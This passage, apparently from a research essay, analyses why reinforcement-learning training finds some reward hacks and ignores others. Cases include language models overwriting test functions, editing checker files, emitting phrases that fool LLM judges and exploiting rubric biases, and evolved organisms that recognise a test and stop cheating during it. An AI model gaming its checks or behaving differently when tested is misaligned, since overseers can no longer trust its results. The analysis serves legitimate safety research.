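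Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it a new trick. A wrong program that passes receives the same reward as a correct one, so the policy gains nothing by switching. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so reward for one did not carry over to the others. Such carry-over probably helped hard-coding prevail in Deng and colleagues' runs. An incomplete check probably leads towards an exploit only when the steps resemble one another enough for their rewards to add up.

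### Matching the final answer

Mathematics rewards usually come from comparing the final answer with a stored solution. Gupta and Joshi found that such checks mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. The checks seldom accept a wrong answer, but they do not evaluate the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

Guessing is a poor exploit for most models. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that always answering "2" would earn the reward on 2.69% of one set of mathematics problems. Training would therefore favor this guess only in a policy that solves fewer than about 3% of the problems.

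A check that allows for rounding also rewards wrong answers that are close, and learning to get close is much easier than learning to be exact. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, answers off by up to 10% earned full reward. By about step 50, the check accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and progress stalled.

Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A model trained this way apparently learns to overestimate or underestimate every time, because no rewards for near misses on the other side pull it back. A check that accepts fewer wrong answers can therefore do more harm if those answers are all too high or all too low.

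Consistent rejection also gives a policy a reward signal it can learn from. When the check rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to solve the problems in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. Developers use rubrics for tasks without a single right answer, such as giving medical advice, and usually have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula for the reward of a response y to a prompt x:

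R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all the criteria.

The formula gives partial credit. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about side effects, 1 for clear language and 1 for good organisation. A clear, well-organised response with the wrong dose and no warning scores 0.2. If the other responses in its group also get the medicine wrong and are harder to read, it has a positive advantage.

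Criteria such as clear language recur across many prompts. A policy that opens every response with a neat bulleted summary might earn the point for organisation each time, whatever the summary contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues call a criterion that is rewarded the same way at every step "a stable target".

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and regularly had a stronger judge grade the model's responses to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. This pattern could arise if the weaker judge's errors changed with the policy, but not if that judge was always too generous by the same amount.

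As a remedy, the researchers made the target less stable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, with the same selection for all responses to a prompt. The stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 50.4% to 56.8% or 57.4% on the science questions, depending on the share ignored, and from 28.2% to 29.2% or 30.1% on the medical ones.

These results support the idea that consistency helps exploits spread, but the effect is partial, since the science score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak. Yang, Guo and colleagues also show that ignoring criteria at random changes only the scale of the average advantage, but adds noise, mostly to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They offer this only as an intuition for why the method works.

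Repeated criteria can also keep a target stable. If three criteria require nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only one step out of eight. Leaving out similar criteria together removes the shared requirement in half of the steps, and this further improved the stronger judge's scores.

### Planted biases in a judge

With an ordinary rubric, researchers can't see which part of a score a response deserved. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with biased judges in CHERRL, a test environment they built to separate the parts. They describe a judge's score as

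J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the judge's combined bias and ε is random noise. Noise varies from one judgement to the next, but B rewards the same features each time.

In CHERRL, one language model grades the response by the rubric, and a second instance of the same model looks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

J_biased = J_clean + αb

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5, while J_clean ranged from 0 to 1. The clean score is itself only an estimate of quality. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses themselves, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

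The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each dataset, they planted one of four biases at a time, favouring particular words, friendly phrases such as blessings, self-praise, or a rigid layout. In the medical runs, the favoured wording was a closing such as "feel free".

A run reached onset when the biased score was clearly higher than the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Because any exact threshold is arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often.

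They then checked whether each feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
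| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly phrases | not reported | none |
| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Layout | not reported | none |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio was associated with an earlier onset. The suggested reason is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the policy produces the feature more often and receives the bonus sooner. But even the highest ratios were only slightly above 1, so these runs hardly tested features that clearly accompany good answers.

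If the order of the six onsets were random, both datasets would still show this pattern one time in 36. The odds ratio also does not account for how common a feature was to begin with, which could explain some of the differences.

Further runs with other bonus sizes weaken the finding. With α at 0.3, the layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but its onset came later, at step 316 rather than step 133 for the words. With α at 1.0, the order was again the reverse of what the researchers expected. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' statement that the relationship held at every bonus size, although the comparisons are between datasets and so don't contradict the order within each one.

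### Phrases that accompany right answers

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments more broadly support the suggested cause. They chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each phrase, they trained the model with a check that accepted any response containing it. They also measured the phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a complete check. These four phrases illustrate the pattern.

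| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A less common phrase spread if it tended to accompany right answers. "Let me verify" did not tend to accompany them, and the model kept solving problems without it, even though the phrase guaranteed a reward. "Reason step by" also accompanied wrong answers, but it was common enough to spread anyway, and the model came to repeat its instructions instead of answering. A policy can thus learn to use a loophole because the loophole is associated with good work, or because the policy already uses it often enough.

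### Patterns that are hard to produce

Finding a bias and exploiting it fully can take very different amounts of time. In five of the six CHERRL runs where the model exploited a bias, its use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began. In the sixth, the layout on VerInstruct spread much more slowly.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was difficult for a small model. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced particular words in every attempt, friendly phrases in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the layout in 66%.

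The layout's share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, while the share for particular words on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. With a larger bonus, the spread did start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for those words and at step 262 instead of 316 for the layout. Difficulty is a plausible explanation for the layout's slow spread, but only one feature on one dataset spread slowly, so something else about that run could be responsible.

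In the two settings with no exploitation, the biased and clean scores stayed close. Friendly phrases are unusual in responses to precise instructions, and a rigid layout is unusual in medical advice. Wang and colleagues think the policy would have needed much longer to discover these features, but did not extend the runs to find out.

### Credit for a printed message

Some checks look for a sign that the model did the work, but the model can produce that sign without doing the work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The model had to write programs that loaded data, trained a predictive model and saved the predictions.

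A program that failed completely received −10. To reward progress, the researchers searched the program's printed output for messages such as "loaded data" and "trained model", and added 0.1 for each one. If the program produced valid predictions, it received its competition score instead, which was usually between −1 and 1.

The search doesn't detect whether the program loaded any data. There were seven messages, so a program that only printed them would score −9.3. A genuine attempt that crashed while loading its data would score about −9.9.

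The researchers warn that if the model in training wrote the messages, it would have an incentive to print them without doing the work. They therefore had a frozen copy of the original model insert the messages into each program before it ran. The model in training doesn't need to write messages under this setup, but the loophole remains because the search would also find any message that model printed.

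Yang, He-Yueya and Liang report no case of this exploit. The policy had some chance to discover it, since it saw the printed output of earlier programs when asked to improve them. But valid predictions usually earned at least eight points more than all seven messages, and the researchers chose only tasks where the original model could produce a valid program within 128 attempts. The policy could therefore get a much larger reward honestly from the start.

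The exploit they did find used the competition score. One task was to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. The agent wrote the competition's scoring formula into its program and searched each test tweet for the phrase that scored highest, without training a model. The researchers attribute this to too little feedback on intermediate steps, since loading the training data correctly was difficult and earned no reward by itself.

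### Judges that nobody would call checkable

Policies also exploit language-model judges, which don't follow a fixed procedure as a test script does. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because its judge accepted those words. In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. It therefore seems wrong to blame exploits on rewards that can be checked.

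Training favours behaviour that keeps earning the reward. A judge that accepts an empty answer nearly every time rewards that behaviour as dependably as a script that accepts stored answers rewards storing them. This is why exposure, which takes the judge's acceptance rate into account, let Lyu and colleagues predict which exploit would appear first.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by making their "python" loophole less reliable. When the check accepted every response containing the word, training collapsed. When it accepted 80% of them, Qwen first drifted towards the exploit and then began to recover after about step 100, probably because it can learn to solve about 86% of these problems without the exploit. When the check accepted 50%, the models didn't exploit the loophole.

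The judge examples show that an exploit can spread when a judge consistently accepts it. They don't show that consistent acceptance can guide a policy to a distant exploit, because a policy can submit an empty answer without any intermediate steps. Rubric judges can also provide that guidance, because they add up credit for separate criteria.

The kind of judge still affects which behaviour gets accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78% of cases, while judges that only classify an answer as right or wrong resisted these patterns. In training, a policy exploited a judge that wrote out its verdicts but not one that only classified answers.

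## Documented exploits compared with the account

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming, and researchers have documented many more since. If training searches locally, these should mostly be exploits that a policy could reach through small, rewarded steps. Four questions help to check each case:

1. Did early behaviour already contain the first move?
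2. Did each further move earn a reward?
3. Did the exploit need moves that earned nothing or lowered the score?
4. Did the search make small gradient updates to one policy, or random changes to many candidates?

The fourth question matters because evolution can reach a distant exploit in one step, through a large random change. A distant exploit found by evolution is therefore weaker evidence against the local-search account of gradient training than one found by GRPO.

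### Loops that pay on every lap

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, developers wanted a boat to finish the race as quickly as possible. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the boat also earned a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The blocks reappeared, and the boat learned to go in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly.

A boat that steers almost at random will hit some of the blocks on its route, so the first step of the exploit probably appeared from the start of training. Each hit earned reward, and returning to a block took only a short stretch of unrewarded steering. The case fits the account, as does the bicycle that rode in circles, but the evidence for the boat is the layout of the game, not measurements of its early behaviour.

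*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides better evidence, from language models trained on small grid puzzles converted into text. In one puzzle, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. It earns a visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its real progress. The researchers used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

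Before training, all four models did badly on both scores. During training, they learned to step onto an arrow tile, step back, and repeat. They found this loop almost immediately and never sampled the policy of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the best policy, which would mean that training missed a larger reward, but their results suggest that the loop earns about as much. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned a visible reward of only about 24 in episodes of 50 steps. If the training episodes were equally long, the loop earned almost the same reward. In that case, the size of the reward can't explain why training settled on the loop. Partial credit can't either, because a boat completing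 laps also collects rewards from arrow tiles, so the difference lay in what the models sampled first.

In a second puzzle, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short path and never found the safe detour. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this result but did not prevent it. Comparing individual steps instead of whole rollouts or letting the models see more of their past moves made no difference.

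The researchers also rewarded the models for choosing less predictable words. A small bonus had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent. Varying individual tokens evidently isn't enough to make a model try a different approach and stick with it for many steps.

### The flipped Lego brick

The robot arm from the beginning of this topic comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The researchers tried several combinations of these rewards:

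| Achievement | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.0 |

Some versions also gave a reward that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick or as the arm carried it towards its place.

The researchers assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But they measured the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm could earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. The article by Krakovna and colleagues suggests that a higher bottom face earned more reward, but one of its authors later clarified in a forum discussion that the reward was a fixed amount for passing the 3 cm threshold. Placing the brick upside down on the other brick would have been a harder way to earn the same shaping reward.

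An arm moving at random near a brick will sometimes knock it, and in some versions of the reward, credit for reaching brought the fingers to the brick. From there, the arm needed only one short manoeuvre to flip the brick and exploit the reward. Stacking the bricks properly earned four times as much, so if the size of the reward alone decided what training finds, the arm would have learned to stack. Training used gradient updates and explored by adding random noise to the arm's movements. The case fits the account well, although Popov and colleagues don't report how often the untrained arm flipped a brick or which version of the reward led to the exploit.

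Another failure in the same project shows how a temporary loss of reward can block intended behaviour. The arm sometimes did not stack the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped shortly before the larger stacking reward began.

Rewarded only for a finished stack, the arm learned nothing on the full task when episodes began with both bricks on the table. It learned with less than an hour of interaction on 16 simulated robots when episodes began at random points along a successful run. Starting closer to the goal had replaced the intermediate rewards. Training could likewise find an exploit without partial credit, for example if some attempts at the working-days task began in a folder where an earlier attempt had already located the score file.

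### An answer that stopped after its first words

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, each only a phrase such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, compared each answer with a reference solution and kept accepting these phrases. In later tests on five collections of questions, it accepted "Thought process:" between 67% and 91% of the time.

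Ordinary answers often begin this way. To train a more robust judge, the researchers collected 20,000 worked solutions from another model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it a wrong answer. Most of these sentences were introductions with little or no content. The policy therefore only had to learn to stop after a common opening phrase, which the judge rewarded immediately.

The judge would also have accepted other worthless answers. Averaged over the five collections, it accepted "Thought process:" 79% of the time, a lone colon 69% and the Chinese word for "solution" 80%. The English phrase and the Chinese word were accepted about equally often, but the examples from the collapsed run are all in English. This is consistent with training favouring exploits close to the policy's usual answers. However, this is only one run, and the acceptance rates come from tests outside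 training.

The policy learned this exploit without seeding, whereas Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy learned no exploits in 300 steps. A more lenient judge may explain part of the difference. The starting policies may also have differed in how likely they were to end an answer early.

### The rewritten test function

In an experiment published in December 2025, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that tested its programs, although nobody had told it that it could. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 992 medium and hard programming problems. As in most of Deng and colleagues' runs, the prompt named the run_tests() function, which the model could replace by writing its own.

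Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers. The researchers counted any such function as an attempt, even if the accompanying program was correct, so this figure includes harmless self-tests. The model wrote these functions occasionally, but not habitually.

At 256 answers per step, a rate of 0.09% produces one such answer about every four steps. Exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. At the starting rate, the model would have produced only 18 to 23 such answers by then. That is close to the 20 to 40 rewards for Prime Intellect's rarest words and far below the roughly 280 in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

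Some of the functions resembled a programmer's ordinary self-test, checking only the simple examples from the problem statement or printing the results without checking them. Others returned immediately without testing anything. A wrong program could earn the full reward with any of these functions, so the policy could move from weak tests to empty ones without losing reward.

The model also began to add the function to correct programs, which would have passed without it. Rewarding these programs also strengthened the habit of writing the function. In some runs, the model first wrote correct programs with a replaced test and later switched to wrong ones. After training, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it gave a correct program but still replaced the test. Models trained without the loophole almost never did this.

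This exploit fits the account because the policy sometimes made the first move, and that move was nearly the whole exploit. We can learn little from it about exploits that need several unrewarded actions. The researchers had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

### Exploits that look remote but take one move

Some of the strangest exploits come from digital evolution, in which software copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes and then tests the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such exploits from researchers who saw them.

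In a university class in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry used an evolved neural network that learned to open with a move extremely far from the centre. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won.

The tic-tac-toe network was close to producing moves that crashed its opponent, even though the students had nothing like that in mind. It chose its coordinates through output units with an exponential function. If such a unit computes eˣ, increasing x from 5 to 20 changes the coordinate from about 148 to about 485 million. A modest change inside the network could therefore produce an enormous move, and random early networks may already have made such moves. A single one won the game, so the network needed no intermediate rewards.

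Also in 1997, the computer scientist Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller that would stop aircraft on a carrier without putting too much stress on the plane or its pilot. Evolution found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

A controller that already braked gently would have had trouble reaching this exploit by small steps, because pressing harder would have increased the stress and lowered its score until the force overflowed. Since evolution found the exploit so quickly, some of the first random controllers probably pressed that hard already. Researchers should therefore measure adjacency from the behaviour at the start of the search, not from the behaviour they want.

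In another project, evolution tried to repair faulty programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and without them the test gave full marks to every program. The exploit needed only one destructive action and no partial credit along the way. It did not help the program responsible outcompete the others, because they now scored just as well. If one rollout in a GRPO group did the same before the software scored the others, they would all get the same score, so every advantage in that group would be zero and training would not strengthen the exploit.

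A much older example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 to invent its own rules of thumb, called heuristics. Eurisko rated its heuristics partly by the discoveries credited to them. One heuristic, H59, got a very high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. Each false credit raised its rating, and adding a name is a single operation, so H59 probably fits the account. However, Eurisko used heuristics to write new heuristics, so it is a poor model of either gradient training or random mutation.

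### Bugs that pay a little at first

Several exploits in simulated physics could be reached in small steps that each raised the score. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims wanted them to walk, but they evolved to be tall and fall over.

If a rigid creature of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass, which is about halfway up, moves sideways by about h/2. Its average speed over ten seconds is therefore about h/20 per second, so every small increase in height raises the score. Evolution could reach tall, toppling creatures through small mutations that were each rewarded.

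In another experiment, Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts quickly. The simulator made larger errors when parts moved faster, and the creatures gained energy from those errors. Faster twitching probably made them swim faster, so this exploit could also have developed in small steps, each of which would have raised the score.

Other bugs needed a more precise trigger. Some of Sims's creatures flew into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a particular way. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the ancestors of these creatures, so we can't tell whether a weaker version of the collision also helped. A mutation could have produced the right collision by chance.

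Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues used a bug that depended on their size. The simulator calculated the movement of small robots in larger time steps to save computing time. Robots with only a few cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out with a strong force that made them drift along. Having fewer cells made the steps larger, but this may not have helped a robot until the steps were large enough for it to sink. Lineages could have lost cells without reward until they reached that size, or the first generations may already have included robots that small.

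### The Q*bert bug

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete each level. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. One agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms in a way that looked random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent's score rose rapidly to nearly a million.

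Completing the level earned points, so the score rewarded the first part of the route to the bug. The hopping that followed used the same moves as normal play. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know what triggers the bug. It might take one extra hop or a long, exact sequence of hops, so the length of the unrewarded part is unknown.

The evolutionary algorithm also searched locally. In each round, it created 798 slightly different copies of one network by adding random noise of a fixed size to its 1.7 million parameters. Each copy played one game, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the next network. By the algorithm's formula, the best copy counts for only about 8% of that average, however high its score, so one lucky game would have changed the policy little. The copies probably triggered the bug repeatedly before the policy learned it.

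The algorithm had many opportunities to find the exploit, since a thousand rounds amount to almost 800,000 games. Of the three five-hour runs, one averaged about 263,000 points and the others about 16,700 and 5,100. The high average is consistent with the researchers' finding that the agent scored low in 22 of 30 test games, because scores of nearly a million points in the other eight would produce it.

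A second algorithm, which estimates a gradient from random changes, did not find the bug in three runs and scored at most 12,775 points. The first algorithm found it in only one of three runs, so the difference is too little evidence to conclude that gradient-like methods miss this bug.

The same experiments produced several exploits that fit the account more clearly. Another Q*bert agent learned to jump off the platforms when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the life the agent lost, and the agent repeated this indefinitely. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. The researchers call this an easy-to-reach local optimum, because it needs no complex behaviour but scores far more than random play.

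The size of the reward also mattered in some games, where agents pursued valuable targets at the expense of the main objective. The researchers suggest that this happened because their training method, unlike some others, did not cap large rewards.

### Organisms that played dead

The case that fits the account worst is an experiment by Charles Ofria, who later studied the evolution of EQU with Lenski. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The software tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while but then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

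This exploit required an organism to stop copying itself during the test and to copy itself faster outside it. An organism that only copied itself faster would have failed the test, while one that only stopped during the test would have passed but gained nothing in its normal environment. One mutation might have produced both abilities, but it seems more likely that the ability to recognise the test survived by chance at first, because it did no harm, and became useful later.

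If so, the population kept a variant until a later mutation made it useful, as in the EQU experiment. GRPO trains only one policy, so the exploit is weaker evidence about gradient training.

Ofria then varied the test inputs, and the organisms found an easier exploit. They performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability r. It passes the test with probability 1 − r and later benefits in a share r of its opportunities, so its expected gain is proportional to

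r(1 − r)

This is highest at r = 0.5, but even a small r brings some gain. Occasional cheating was therefore rewarded from the first small step, unlike recognising the test.

### Verdicts

In this table, "probably" marks an answer inferred from how the task or simulator worked.

| Exploit | First move present early? | Further moves rewarded? | Unrewarded moves needed? | Search | Fits the account? |
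| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoastRunners circling | Probably | Yes, at each block | Short returns | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Boat Race loop | Yes | Yes, at each tile entry | One step back | Gradient | Yes |
| Flipped Lego brick | Probably | Reaching, in some versions | Probably a short push | Gradient | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | Yes | Stopping earned the reward | No | Gradient | Yes |
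| Replaced test function | Yes, but rarely | One move was enough | No | Gradient | Yes |
| Eurisko's H59 | Unknown | One move was enough | Probably not | Heuristics writing heuristics | Probably |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Probably | One move was enough | No | Evolution | Yes |
| Aircraft force overflow | Probably | One change was enough | Probably not | Evolution | Probably |
| Tall, falling creatures | Probably | Yes, with height | No | Evolution | Yes |
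| Colliding body parts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Evolution | Undecided |
| Q*bert bug | Yes, completing the level | Up to the end of the level | Unknown | Evolution strategy | Undecided |
| Playing dead | Unknown | Probably not | Probably | Evolution | Poorly |

None of the gradient-trained cases clearly needed a long series of unrewarded moves. But in several, the whole exploit took only one or two moves, so those cases support the claim about sampling more than the claim about partial credit.

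### The selection problem

The table includes only exploits that a search found, so it can show that searches sometimes find remote exploits, but not that training usually misses them.

Researchers can't tell from a list of exploits whether training favors nearby loopholes unless they know how many nearby and remote loopholes there were. Suppose a set of tasks has 900 nearby loopholes and 100 remote ones, and training finds a tenth of each kind. The list contains 90 nearby exploits and 10 remote ones, although distance made no difference. Now suppose there are 10 nearby loopholes and 990 remote ones, and training finds five of each. The list is evenly divided, although training was about 100 times as likely to find a given nearby loophole as a given remote one.

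People also choose which exploits to report. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers are more likely to submit a story about a program that made its opponent crash than one about a program that learned to print the same answer every time, so the collection probably contains too many exploits that seem remote. Exploits that resemble good work may go unreported because nobody notices them.

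Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Anyone who knows about the exponential output units can easily describe a short route to the distant tic-tac-toe move, but nobody in the class had predicted it. Hindsight may have biased the inferred answers in the table in the same way.

Collections of documented exploits rarely include unsuccessful searches. EleutherAI reported slow learning that persisted when the researchers trained on single answers, gave feedback on first attempts, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, but such a collection would have no entry for those runs.

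## Loopholes that were open and went unused

If training searches locally, many loopholes should go unused, including some that would earn a high reward. Researchers can test this prediction with training runs in which a known loophole stayed open and the model never used it. But such a run supports the local-search account only if the exploit would have raised the reward, the model could carry it out, and training lasted long enough.

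In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the score, "revealed" if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually adopts it. An unused loophole is an incentive that is present but not pursued. Krueger and colleagues warn that such an incentive may still have been revealed, since a learner can fail to pursue it because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck.

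At least four other explanations could account for an unused loophole:

- The model can't carry out the exploit. Researchers can check this by asking for the exploit or describing it in the prompt.
- Honest work pays as well. A model whose programs already pass all ten working-days tests gains nothing by storing answers. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that exploits with high exposure did not spread on easy problems.
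- The run was too short, as Wang and colleagues suspected of the two settings in which their policy never exploited the judge's planted bias.
- The training software penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy.

If training searches locally, remote exploits should take longer to find, so the effects of run length and local search are hard to separate. The most informative studies therefore compare runs of equal length that differ only in how likely the starting model is to use the exploit.

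The penalty can also produce the same pattern as local search. Suppose a policy switches completely to an exploit that the starting model used with probability p, and otherwise behaves as before. The usual penalty, called the KL penalty, is then β ln(1/p) per rollout, where β is a weight that the developers choose. For an exploit that started at one in a million, this is about 0.28 if β is 0.02 and about 1.4 if β is 0.1. If the exploit earns a reward of 1, the penalty leaves most of the gain at the smaller weight and exceeds it at the larger one. Because the penalty grows as p shrinks, a large β discourages remote exploits even if the policy has already found them.

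### Two editable files and eight models

The arithmetic puzzle used by Khalifa and colleagues comes closest to the ideal comparison. The model has to return both the puzzle file and the file that checks the answer, so it can cheat in the same response where it would otherwise write its solution.

Eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on these puzzles using GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles instead, although each sampled at least 120,000 rollouts with the loophole open.

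The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before repeating the reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions and, as developers commonly do, kept only those that passed the check, which left 15,599. O4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had asked it to, so about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 190, were hacks.

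After fine-tuning, the models still cheated on almost no puzzles, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked between 80% and 90% during training, and both models cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation. The rates for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and the rate for Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

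The speed is about what we would expect from exposure. If a fine-tuned model cheats as often as its examples did, it produces about three successful hacks per step of 32 puzzles with eight rollouts each. At that rate, it would take about 90 steps to earn 280 rewards, roughly the number that the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments needed.

Fine-tuning on so many solutions changes a model in other ways, so Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning. This time, the model hardly ever cheated and learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

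This comparison deals with most rival explanations. Cheating would have earned full reward on the remaining 22% of the puzzles, so honest work earned less. The run was no shorter than the one in which the same model learned to cheat, and a network of this size can write a function that always returns True. The published training settings list no KL penalty, and if there was one, it would have favoured the model whose starting policy already included some cheating.

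However, the examples also showed that the checker would accept an altered file, which the other models could discover only by trying it. The examples may therefore have done more than raise the probability of cheating.

### How many examples it takes

Smaller models might have left loopholes unused because they had seen too few hacks. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They raised the share of hacks by replacing honest examples, so the amount of fine-tuning stayed the same.

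All three models started cheating latest in the 5% runs. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every dose. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, but both reached 45–52% at the higher doses.

The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on fewer than 20% of the puzzles after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but on about 80% after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000. This fits an account based on likelihood, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the proportions in its data. But the larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which may have made solving the puzzles honestly more competitive with cheating.

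A higher starting propensity should make an exploit spread sooner. It should also raise the final level, probably because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout earns the reward, whether by cheating or by solving the puzzle. A policy that learned to solve many puzzles before cheating became common may therefore keep solving them.

Without any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat on about 60% of the puzzles, three times the level it reached when 5% of its fine-tuning examples were hacks. A simple dose effect does not easily explain this difference. Training on 1,900 honest solutions may have improved the model's arithmetic or made its original way of cheating less likely.

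### The loophole each model ignored

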